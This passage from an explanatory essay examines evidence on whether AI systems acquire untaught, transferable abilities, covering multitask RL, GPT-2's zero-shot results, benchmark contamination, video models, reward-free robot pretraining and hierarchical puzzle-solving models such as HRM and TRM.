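Obando-Ceron and colleagues also plotted MR.Q's internal states in two dimensions and found that different tasks formed well-separated clusters, whereas in the plain agent the clusters overlapped. They regard the separation as a sign of good structure. Separation keeps a network from confusing its tasks, but a network that stores each skill separately should also show it, so the plots don't show that the tasks share anything.

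### Adding tasks without forgetting old ones

Newt's transfer test used a fresh copy of the agent for each new task, which kept training on one task from harming performance on others. When a network trains only on a new task, its updates are based on that task alone. If the new task's gradients conflict with those of the old tasks, the updates to the shared parameters harm performance on the old tasks, and no further training on those tasks offsets the harm.

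Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, measured how much an agent forgets when it learns new tasks. They took an agent that had learned 70 control tasks with TD-MPC2, the method from which Hansen and colleagues developed Newt, and taught it ten new tasks together. They kept a few recordings of the old tasks, but the agent could no longer practise them. They compared several ways of protecting the old skills, including their own method, MACR.

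| Method | Protection for old skills | Old performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | none | 34.6% |
| Experience replay | mixes recordings of old tasks into the training | 42.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | penalises changes to parameters that mattered for old tasks | 86.0% |
| MACR | penalises changes to the network's outputs on old recordings | 93.5% |

Elastic weight consolidation kept most of the old skills, but the agent then learned little that was new. Shen and colleagues suggest that the new tasks needed some of the parameters that the penalty kept from changing. MACR lets parameters change as long as the agent still makes the same predictions and choices in the old situations. It also restricts each change to a recombination of patterns already in the network's weights. With both measures, the agent averaged about 73 out of 100 on the new tasks and 43 on the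 old ones, which it had not been strong at to begin with.

Without the penalty on outputs, the score on old tasks fell to 17. The network keeps its old skills mainly because the researchers stored examples of them and trained it to preserve them. Learning many tasks had not by itself enabled it to learn more without forgetting. People forget too, but they don't usually lose two-thirds of an old skill when they learn a new one.

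### Data from many robots

Robotics researchers hope for transfer partly because each laboratory has little data of its own. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. On robots with small datasets, RT-1-X, a network trained on the whole pool, succeeded about 50% more often than methods trained on each robot's own data. It gained nothing from the pool on robots with large datasets, where the collaboration needed a much larger network to get an improvement.

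This fits the idea that sharing parameters lets one task use another's data. Recordings from another robot arm are a poor substitute for recordings from the same arm, so they help most when the arm has few of its own. A small network may also lack the capacity to learn from both.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence took pooling further with π0.5, a model trained on data from several kinds of robot and from the web. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though most of the chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, were familiar from training. The model did worse when the company's researchers left the recordings of other robots out of the training.

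### How far the help reaches

The MACR experiments show unusually directly what an agent reuses. Before training on a new task, the agent explores it briefly at random. MACR then checks which of the 70 old tasks' settings best predict how things move, and which best predict reward. It starts training from those settings.

In the run that Shen and colleagues tabulate, the agent learned all five new tasks from one domain by drawing on old tasks with the same simulated body. To make a two-legged walker run, it drew on walking backwards and running backwards. To swing a pendulum upright, it drew on spinning the pendulum. The other five tasks used a robot arm, and the old tasks matched to them were less similar. To lock a door, for example, the agent took its predictions of movement from a basketball task and its predictions of reward from opening a drawer.

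Choosing a starting point this way raised the average score on new tasks from about 67 to 73, but there were only three runs per method, with a spread of about 7 points between runs, so the improvement could be chance. The agent also needs to have learned a related task well. It did poorly at making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and its scores on the two related tasks, standing and hopping backwards, had been only 0.47 and 0.22.

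Newt is also limited by its trouble with unfamiliar words. Hansen and colleagues asked it to push objects it had not encountered before. When the instruction named the object correctly, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time. When they replaced the correct name with "cube", a word from its training, it succeeded 21% of the time. Newt could evidently push some new objects but could not follow a new instruction to do so. The effect was reversed for picking objects up, where Newt succeeded 10.5% of the time with the correct word and never with "cube". Newt had seen only one fixed instruction for each of its 200 tasks, so it had very little to learn from about how words relate to actions.

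Newt also did worst, relative to simpler methods, in domains whose tasks have the least in common. On Atari games, it was often no better than an agent that only imitated the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect this is because many of the games share little except their controls.

By late 2026, the best-controlled results showed large gains when the new task involved a familiar kind of body, object or movement. Agents mostly learned faster, but they still needed a reward or demonstrations for each new task. Training on superficially similar tasks did not always help. Gato's pretraining included dozens of other Atari games but gave it no advantage at *Boxing*.

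## Whether training without task labels produces untaught abilities

In 2019, OpenAI tried training a model without the rewards and demonstrations that agents such as Newt need for each task. Its researchers trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in ordinary web pages, then asked it to answer questions, summarise articles and translate. It could do all three to some extent, though nobody had set them as tasks during training. These results are directly relevant to Agüera y Arcas's premise that predicting text well takes many abilities.

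### How predicting text can teach a task

A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one given all the words before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

The model predicts tokens, which can be words or parts of words, so the task is usually called next-token prediction. In training, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

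Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The French word for cheese is fromage". A model that has learned no French might give "fromage" a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of 6.9, while one that has learned some vocabulary might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 0.7. Training changes the parameters to lower the total penalty, so it favours learning the vocabulary, even though nobody has marked the sentence as a translation exercise.

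Radford and colleagues made the argument more exact. A translation example can be written as a line of text that contains an instruction to translate, the English and then the French. Supervised training would penalise errors only on the French words, while next-token prediction penalises errors on every word, so a model that predicts the whole line as well as possible also translates as well as possible. In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn tasks in this format, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Real web pages are much messier, and no model predicts them perfectly.

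One reason to expect slow learning is that most words in a text have nothing to do with any given task. If one word in a million depends on knowing French, learning the French in the example lowers the average penalty by only about six millionths. Almost any improvement in grammar or spelling would lower it more.

The researchers also had a practical reason to use web text. The two most ambitious multitask projects in language processing had trained on 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and an objective. If each combination counts as one example of a task, and a system needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, people would have to build a great many datasets by hand. The web already contained demonstrations of many tasks.

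### GPT-2 and GPT-3

To collect varied text of reasonable quality, Radford and colleagues took pages that Reddit users had linked to, provided the link had received at least three "karma" points from other users. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They trained models of four sizes, the largest of which was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

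GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight collections of text that researchers use to test language models, without training on any of them. The exception was a collection whose compilers had shuffled the sentences, which removes any connection between one sentence and the next. The seven records were GPT-2's strongest results, but they mostly measure how well it predicts text from new sources, and prediction was the one task it had trained on. Its results on other tasks were mixed. The comparisons below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model.

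| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% for the previous best system, over 92% for people |
| Answering questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that can search documents |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 32.8 for the best system |
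| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations |
| Translating English into French | 5 | slightly more for replacing each word using a bilingual word list |

On CoQA, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. It often used simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries read like real ones but got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

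Some of the tests gave GPT-2 more help than "zero-shot" suggests. The translation prompts included example pairs of sentences, so they would count as few-shot under the GPT-3 paper's definition. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 52.7%, below the earlier record of 59.2%. It beat the record, with 63.2%, only after the researchers added a filter for this task that blocked very common words.

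To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after the article, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that people often put before a summary. Without it, the average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so GPT-2 had learned something about what the shorthand calls for. But "TL;DR:" is also very close to a label, because it marks which part of a page is the summary, even though people wrote it for their readers and not for a machine.

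GPT-2 answered about five times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest of the four models, and OpenAI expected further gains from more data and computation. GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters, confirmed this a year later by scoring much higher than GPT-2 on CoQA.

GPT-3 also made much more use of in-context learning. Next-token prediction helps explain how this could arise, because each prediction depends on all the earlier text. If a page lists countries and their capitals, a model can predict the tenth capital better by using the pattern in the first nine. Training on such text rewards a model for picking up patterns, including new ones, from what it has just read. A prompt with worked examples has the same form as such a list.

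### What "untaught" can mean

People may call an ability untaught because the training data contained nothing like the task, or only because the data contained the task without labels. GPT-2's translation and summarising were untaught in the second, weaker sense, since WebText contained translated phrases and "TL;DR" summaries. A test can also give a false impression of an untaught ability if the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

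Success on a task that was absent from the training data is evidence that the model can handle other new tasks. If the task was present but unlabelled, success shows that people needn't prepare a dataset for each task. That is a large practical gain, but the model might still be limited to tasks demonstrated on the web. If the test questions themselves appeared in the training data, success is poor evidence for either conclusion.

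GPT-2's French translation shows that a model may need very little demonstration of a task to learn it. The researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from WebText, so the translation results surprised them. A second search found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly a five-hundredth of what earlier projects on translation without paired sentences had used. GPT-2 translated better into English, where it could draw on its much greater experience of the language. It had therefore combined a little French with a general command of English, which is more than storing a separate skill, but its training did include some translation.

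To find out whether the demonstrations were necessary, one would have to remove them all, retrain the model and repeat the test. This is expensive, and it is hard to be sure that no demonstrations are left.

### Searching for test questions in the training data

Radford and colleagues checked for test material in WebText, GPT-2's training data, by comparing eight-word sequences. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in the common language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own training sets. About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in WebText. GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those passages, which added at most 1 point to its overall CoQA score. WebText revealed the answer to only one of the 273 pronoun puzzles. Overlap with the training data therefore explains little of GPT-2's performance.

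However, matching words finds only copies that keep the original wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that look different from a test question but teach what is needed to answer it. One question in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a function that does the same job by a different method, with different names for its parts. The two solutions share few sequences of words, but a model that has learned one needs to work out little more to write the other.

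Researchers searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. A network turned each text into a vector, giving texts with similar content similar directions. A language model then judged whether the closest matches to each test question were duplicates. Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces, and all the filters together caught 0.6% of those for MBPP.

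In a manual check, the judging model wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate texts as duplicates. It judged 100 matches for each question, so errors at that rate would give nearly every question a false match. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is reliable despite these errors because 40% of the close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

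Finding a duplicate does not show that it raised a model's score. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a test and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. The model had apparently learned how to answer that kind of question, because memorised answers would not have helped with the other half.

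They call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to the rest of a test but not to related tests. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is mixed. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test for MuSR, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the test was probably too hard to show a modest improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems substantially raised accuracy on a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. Semantic duplicates of a set of logic puzzles barely improved accuracy on either half of the set.

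The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of contamination by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR questions. On MuSR questions that had no duplicates, three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. But the researchers based this amount on how often duplicates of each MBPP exercise occur in Olmo's data. MBPP exercises are simple and common, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR questions. The experiment shows that a small amount of contamination can raise scores, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated published scores.

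Even training on exact copies of a benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two similar models. The one trained on three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3%, and the one trained on none of them averaged 42.5%. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. Contamination raises scores, but finding it doesn't prove that a model would have failed without it.

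Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own project. If developers can put examples of every common task into the training data, users may not care how well the model does on anything else. That is reasonable for someone who wants help with ordinary programming, but less reassuring for someone with an unusual problem. Abilities learned from those examples also could not be called untaught.

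### What later training adds

GPT-2 was trained only to predict text. Developers now usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers, and with reinforcement learning based on people's judgments or automatic checks. Both are forms of supervision that developers can aim at particular tasks.

Olmo 3 shows how overlap between training and test data makes it harder to tell whether an ability was untaught. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of exercises from MBPP, a programming benchmark, in the data for every stage of the model's training. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles used to report Olmo 3's performance. The developers have since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could discover the overlap only because the developers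 had published the data.

A current chatbot's success on a task that looks new therefore reflects its whole training and doesn't show what prediction alone contributed. Testers can instead use the base model, the version from before the later training stages, if the developer makes it available. But base models often continue a prompt instead of following it, so they may score low on tasks they could do.

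### Video models

Models that generate video offer a second test of the idea, with very different training data. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, liken Google's 2025 model Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning. The researchers work at Google. Veo 3 turns an opening image and a written instruction into an eight-second video. Like many such models, it learned partly by removing artificial noise from its training videos.

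The researchers posed each task as a request for a short video. To detect edges in a photograph, for instance, they asked for a video in which every edge became a black outline while the objects faded away. They generated 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, they made 12 videos each and judged the results themselves, and they measured seven tasks more systematically.

Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos and found edges in 11. It outlined separate objects in four, led a mouse through a maze in two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. The researchers write that Veo 3 had no explicit training in the perception tasks they tried, apart from removing noise. They regard any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. But one success in 12 is weak evidence of an ability, especially on tasks where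 a lucky guess can look right.

The seven measured tasks are more informative. On mazes laid out on a 5 × 5 grid, Veo 3 found a correct path within ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, its predecessor by a few months. The improvement is large, but ten attempts make both figures look better than a user's experience would be. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only about one attempt in seven would reach 78%, because

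1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Correcting for guessing matters even more in a test where the model had to line up between one and nine animals from a picture without losing or adding any. Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts up to 93% of the time. Guessing would succeed within ten attempts 69% of the time, and Veo 2 did about that well. Veo 3's best of ten attempts at edge detection scored 0.77, while a specialised program scored 0.90. Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object.

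Google's service passes each instruction for Veo 3 through a language model that rewrites it, and the researchers think this language model, rather than Veo 3, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably solve three of the main tasks, including the mazes, from the picture alone. The rewriting is therefore unlikely to explain the maze results, but they did not check all 62 tasks.

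Veo 3's results also depended on the prompt. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best wording beat the worst by as much as 64 percentage points. Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a low score may understate what the model can do. But trying many wordings and keeping the best also gives the model help with that particular task. Veo 3 outlined objects better on a green background than on a white one, perhaps because it had trained on many videos with green screens. If so, it was using something familiar from its training data for a new purpose.

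### Replaying familiar patterns

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues reported much weaker results in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025). They wrote 59 prompts in 12 categories, such as geometry, physics, counting and medical images, and made six videos per prompt with each of six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the videos from 0 to 4. The best model, OpenAI's Sora 2, averaged 1.72, and the standard version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45.

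Their explanation is that the models replay patterns from their training videos instead of applying general principles. A model trained on a lot of video can produce something that looks right without working out what the instruction requires. Veo 3's results fit this explanation. It averaged 1.89 for keeping the picture stable but only 0.54 for following the instruction. In geometry, it tended to draw symmetrical or recognisable figures instead of the lines the prompt specified. When a task called for handling a particular cucumber, it made a new cucumber appear.

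The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the models could do harder tasks reliably. Guo's benchmark is small, and another AI model graded the results. But replay is the strongest alternative explanation for both the successes and the failures, since an ordinary film may contain much of what a "new" task needs. Google hasn't published Veo 3's training data, so outsiders can't search it as Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo's.

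Robert Geirhos, who worked on the Veo 3 study, gives a general reply in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' views. He argues that generating a scene requires a network to learn much more about the world than labelling a photograph does. A network can label a photograph "cow" just by detecting grass, but to generate the scene it must get the cow, the grass, the light and the shadows right. Radford's group made the same argument for text, and it has the same gap, because a model doesn't necessarily learn everything that its training rewards. For example, when Veo 3 added an extra cucumber, the scene was convincing but didn't follow the task.

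A better reply is to test the models on a task that cannot have been in the data. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, published in November 2026, invented one for this purpose. It scrambles the colours of an image, where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, from 0 to 255:

- new red = 255 − b
- new green = g
- new blue = r + 128, minus 256 if the sum is above 255.

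An orange pixel with values (200, 100, 50) becomes a pinkish one with values (205, 100, 72). The researchers described the rule in words in every prompt and varied the number of worked examples. They used two newer models, Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1, without further training.

With the description alone, Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the image unchanged. With one example, its error fell in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts the researchers tried on still images. With four examples, the error fell further in 28 of the 32. Since nobody had used this rule before, the model can't have memorized the answer.

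Omni 1.1 may not have learned the rule, though. An example that showed only the scrambled image helped nearly as much as a complete pair. One scrambled image shows which colours the result should contain but not which original colour turns into which. Omni 1.1 could therefore have reduced its error by imitating the palette, or the image could have helped it apply the written rule. Hochlehnert and colleagues distinguish recognising a task, when an example makes clear which task the prompt describes, from learning one. They note that a falling error isn't enough to tell the two apart without further controls.

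Both patterns appeared in other tasks. One example gave most of the benefit when the difficulty was the format, such as which colours should represent which directions of a surface. On mazes and on grids that change according to an invented rule, Omni 1.1's errors fell more gradually as examples were added, as they would if the model were learning. On some reasoning tasks, extra examples made results worse, apparently because the models mixed up elements from different examples. Specialised programs still did better than the models.

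So simple replay no longer adequately explains what video models do, at least for the invented task. A weaker version of that explanation is still possible, in which the models recombine familiar operations when an example shows which ones to use. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that they don't expect in-context learning to create entirely new abilities.

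It is also unclear how much of the ability comes from video. Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 combine video with language, and the researchers ask whether a model trained on video alone would learn from examples at all. Kataoka and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much a combined model gets from images and how much from text. Until someone trains a video-only version, these results are a less independent test of the hypothesis than they first appear.

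### Agents that explore without a reward

Some researchers have applied the same idea to agents. In reward-free pretraining, an agent acts in a simulated world without a goal and learns what its actions lead to. It then receives a goal and has to act well immediately.

This can work because the value of a behaviour has two parts, where it takes the agent and how good it is to be there. Suppose that, over the near future, behaviour A brings a robot to a window six times and to a door twice, while behaviour B brings it to the window once and to the door seven times. If somebody now offers 1 point per visit to the door, A is worth 2 points and B is worth 7, so the robot should choose B. If the points are for the window, it should choose A. The robot needs no further practice in either case, because it learned the numbers of visits before anyone mentioned points. In general,

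Q(s, a) = sum over situations s′ of M(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

where M counts expected future visits to s′, with later visits counting for less, and r is the reward.

A real robot can be in too many situations to list, so the "forward–backward" method approximates M by multiplying the outputs of two trained networks. One network, F, summarises where a behaviour leads, and the other, B, summarises each destination. When given a reward, the software averages r(s) · B(s) over a sample of stored situations. This produces a short list of numbers, z, which the controller takes as an input to select its behaviour. So z serves as the task in p(output | input, task).

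In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this method to control a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They pretrained the controller in simulation and then gave the robot rewards for moving at a certain speed, crouching or raising an arm. It did each of these without further training. When they added together the rewards for walking backwards and raising its arms, it did both at once. They could also give it a pose to reach or a recorded movement to copy.

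The pretraining used no task rewards, but it did include some supervision. The researchers supplied 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and rewarded the controller for moving in a similar style. They also penalised it for unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit. The recordings had no labels, but they still showed people walking, dancing and fighting, much as web pages contain examples of translation.

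In simulation, Li and colleagues tested the controller on 175 movements from a different collection, and it followed them about as accurately as those in its training data. On ten unfamiliar poses, its average error was about a third higher than on familiar ones, though the researchers caution that the two sets may differ in difficulty. They acknowledge that the controller's range of behaviours depends on the movements used in training.

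While standing on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight on its body, the real robot lost its balance within five seconds. The researchers then searched for a better z, using a reward for keeping the raised foot off the ground, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. This required a new reward and more practice, but no change to the controller's parameters.

A short list of numbers also can't represent every possible reward, so some different goals will produce the same z. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) examines when exact versions of F and B exist. It proposes a method that learns to predict the results of one fixed behaviour, then improves that behaviour by a single step for each new reward rather than seeking the best behaviour for it. Across ten sets of simulated tasks, this raised performance without further training by 24% on average.

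These agents' abilities are untaught in a stricter sense than GPT-2's, because a user can specify a reward that nobody used in training. But the agents pursue these new goals in a familiar environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such an agent as one that can pursue many rewards in a fixed environment, with the same possible actions and physical laws. *P-BFM* (2026) describes an attempt to loosen this restriction for humanoid robots. The method learns a z that specifies what to do regardless of the terrain, and a controller that uses the robot's view of the terrain to determine how to do it.

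## Whether hierarchical learning produces reusable skills

P-BFM separates what a humanoid robot should do from how it should move, and researchers who study hierarchical learning want to divide long tasks in a similar way. They hope that a system will learn skills, such as opening a door or climbing stairs, that it can recombine for new tasks. If a system learned reusable skills like these, its success at many tasks would be a good reason to expect success at others, because most new tasks would require few new skills.

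Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a decades-old idea. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call it promising but write that it is still unclear what makes a good division of a task, or which problems benefit from one.

### Options

The standard definition of a reusable part comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who called it an option. An option has three components:

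- an initiation set, the situations in which the agent may start the option
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation while the option is running
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

Opening a door is one example of an option. The agent can start this option only where there is a door. It follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops once the door is open. The agent then picks another option. A single movement counts as an option that lasts one step, so the same learning methods work for short and long courses of action.

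Options can reduce the number of sequences an agent has to search. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has four possible actions at each step. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. If the agent instead has four options that each last ten steps, it makes only ten choices, so there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. If exactly one sequence earned a reward, an agent choosing options at random would find it after about a million attempts on average, while an agent choosing single actions would never find it in practice. Options also make it easier to learn from a success, because the agent has to work out which of ten choices mattered rather than which of a hundred.

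These savings depend on having the right options. With 20 options instead of four, the number of sequences rises to about ten trillion. If the solution needs a movement that none of the options contains, every sequence fails. The agent could keep its single actions as a fallback, but then the search would be enormous again. An engineer who writes suitable options by hand has also solved much of the task, which is a form of task-specific supervision. Options are evidence of general ability only if the system finds them itself and they help with tasks that weren't used to form them.

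### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and Tsinghua University announced a network with two levels built into its design. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say the design was inspired by the brain, where some slower regions guide faster ones. The model, HRM, has only 27 million parameters and was not pretrained on text.

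HRM keeps two sets of numbers, a low-level state and a high-level state, and updates them with two small transformers, L and H:

- low ← L(low, high, puzzle)
- high ← H(high, low).

L runs several times for each run of H (twice in the published experiments), and the network repeats this cycle before it reads an answer from the high-level state. Wang and colleagues describe H as a slow, abstract planner and L as a fast worker that fills in details. L reaches a partial result while the plan stays fixed, then H revises the plan and L starts again.

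After HRM has produced a complete answer, an outer loop can run both levels again from the states they have reached, for up to 16 passes. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters. An extra output estimates whether it is better to stop or continue.

This hierarchy is looser than Sutton's. The high level doesn't choose from a list of skills, and the design doesn't force either level to learn parts useful in more than one puzzle.

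The researchers trained HRM on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on about 1,000 examples each of very hard Sudokus and large mazes. It solved 55% of the Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none. It scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The researchers call HRM a "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

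An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, about half HRM's score. But the transformer lacked both the two levels and the outer loop, so the comparison can't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

### Separating the hierarchy from the outer loop

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the claimed 41%. Some drop was likely, since nobody had matched the public and hidden tasks for difficulty. A network that had only fitted the public tasks could have fallen to 10% or less, so 32% is impressive for such a small model. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

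The testers then replaced L and H with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two designs did equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop made far more difference than the two-level design. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled it. Citing ARC Prize's results, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which presents a simpler successor to HRM, reports that the outer loop raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-level design raised it from 35.7% to 39%.

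Most of the loop's benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass. Training the network to improve its own answers evidently made its first answers better.

### Training on the test puzzles' own examples

ARC Prize's most important finding about general ability is that HRM had trained on the example pairs of grids from every task the researchers later tested it on. This was not cheating, because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden. HRM's training data included example pairs from 960 tasks, of which 400 were the test tasks, 400 came from the official training set, and 160 came from a similar collection called ConceptARC.

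ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks, more than half of HRM's training tasks, and trained it only on the test puzzles' own examples. HRM still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its original score. If it had learned reusable skills, such as "count the objects" or "fill the enclosed area", its score should have dropped sharply. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns a separate solution for each puzzle and stores it in the network's parameters.

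HRM could still have transferred learning between puzzles in this experiment, because the network trained on all 400 test puzzles together. An earlier method by Liao and Gu, which trains a new network on each puzzle alone, scores 21%. ARC Prize speculates that HRM would do about as well under the same restriction, but did not have time to test this. If that is right, about 20 of HRM's 41 points depend on training with other puzzles, which is more than ARC Prize's description of transfer as "limited" suggests.

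The way HRM receives a puzzle is a clearer limit on its generality. It gets one grid and a code that identifies the puzzle and any rotation or recolouring applied to it. During training, it has to learn which transformation goes with each code. It never receives the example pairs and the test grid together, whereas a person looks at the examples, works out the rule and applies it.

In the notation p(output | input, task), HRM's identifier is the task. Newt used English instructions for this, so a new instruction could at least share words with an old one. HRM's identifiers are arbitrary, so one that was absent from training carries no information about the rule. HRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained it on that puzzle's examples. In ARC Prize's test on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, training and solving together took more than nine hours.

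The developers told ARC Prize that they had tried giving HRM the examples directly. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but giving it identifiers worked much better on the small ARC set. The limit may therefore come from the shortage of data rather than the two-level design. Either way, the published HRM is poor evidence that a system can pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

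### A smaller network with one level

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in October 2025. TRM has one two-layer network, while HRM has two four-layer networks. One version of TRM uses attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to determine which parts of its input are relevant to each other. Another replaces attention with fixed connections between positions in the grid. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved, with ARC-AGI results from the public sets.

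| Puzzle | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Mazes | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |

TRM with attention beat HRM on every puzzle with about a quarter of the parameters, but the version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes. A separate network was trained for each kind of puzzle, so these results, like DQN's scores, show what one method can learn across separate networks rather than what a single network can do.

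Jolicoeur-Martineau also offers a simpler account of HRM's two levels, in which the high-level state is the current answer and the low-level state is working notes. TRM updates its notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. It uses the same network for both steps. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM a separate network for each, its Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.4%, even though it had twice as many parameters.

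Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that hierarchy is unnecessary, which is right about separate planner and worker networks, at least when training examples are scarce. But TRM keeps two states and updates one more often than the other. Accuracy fell to 71.9% with only one state and to 77.6% with seven. Keeping intermediate work separate from the answer evidently helps, but that doesn't amount to having reusable skills, any more than pencilling possible digits into the corner of a Sudoku square does.

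The training method made the largest difference. HRM's training traces an error back through only the last update of each state. TRM solved 56.5% of the Sudokus when trained this way, little better than HRM. Tracing errors back through a full cycle of seven updates raised TRM's score to 87.4%.

Two months later, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, traced the success of these networks mainly to recurrence, the repeated use of the same layers. They compared a four-layer network that ran eight times with a 32-layer network that ran once. Both used the same amount of computation, but the 32-layer network had eight times as many parameters. The four-layer network scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, and the 32-layer network scored 23.75%. An improved version of the repeating network, which kept the puzzle identifiers but had no division into planner and worker, reached 53.8% on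 ARC-AGI-1 and 16% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What happens when the identifier is wrong

In December 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much TRM depends on its identifiers. Their copy of TRM, which ARC Prize had released for checking its results, scored 40% on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The score fell to zero when they replaced each identifier with a blank or random one.

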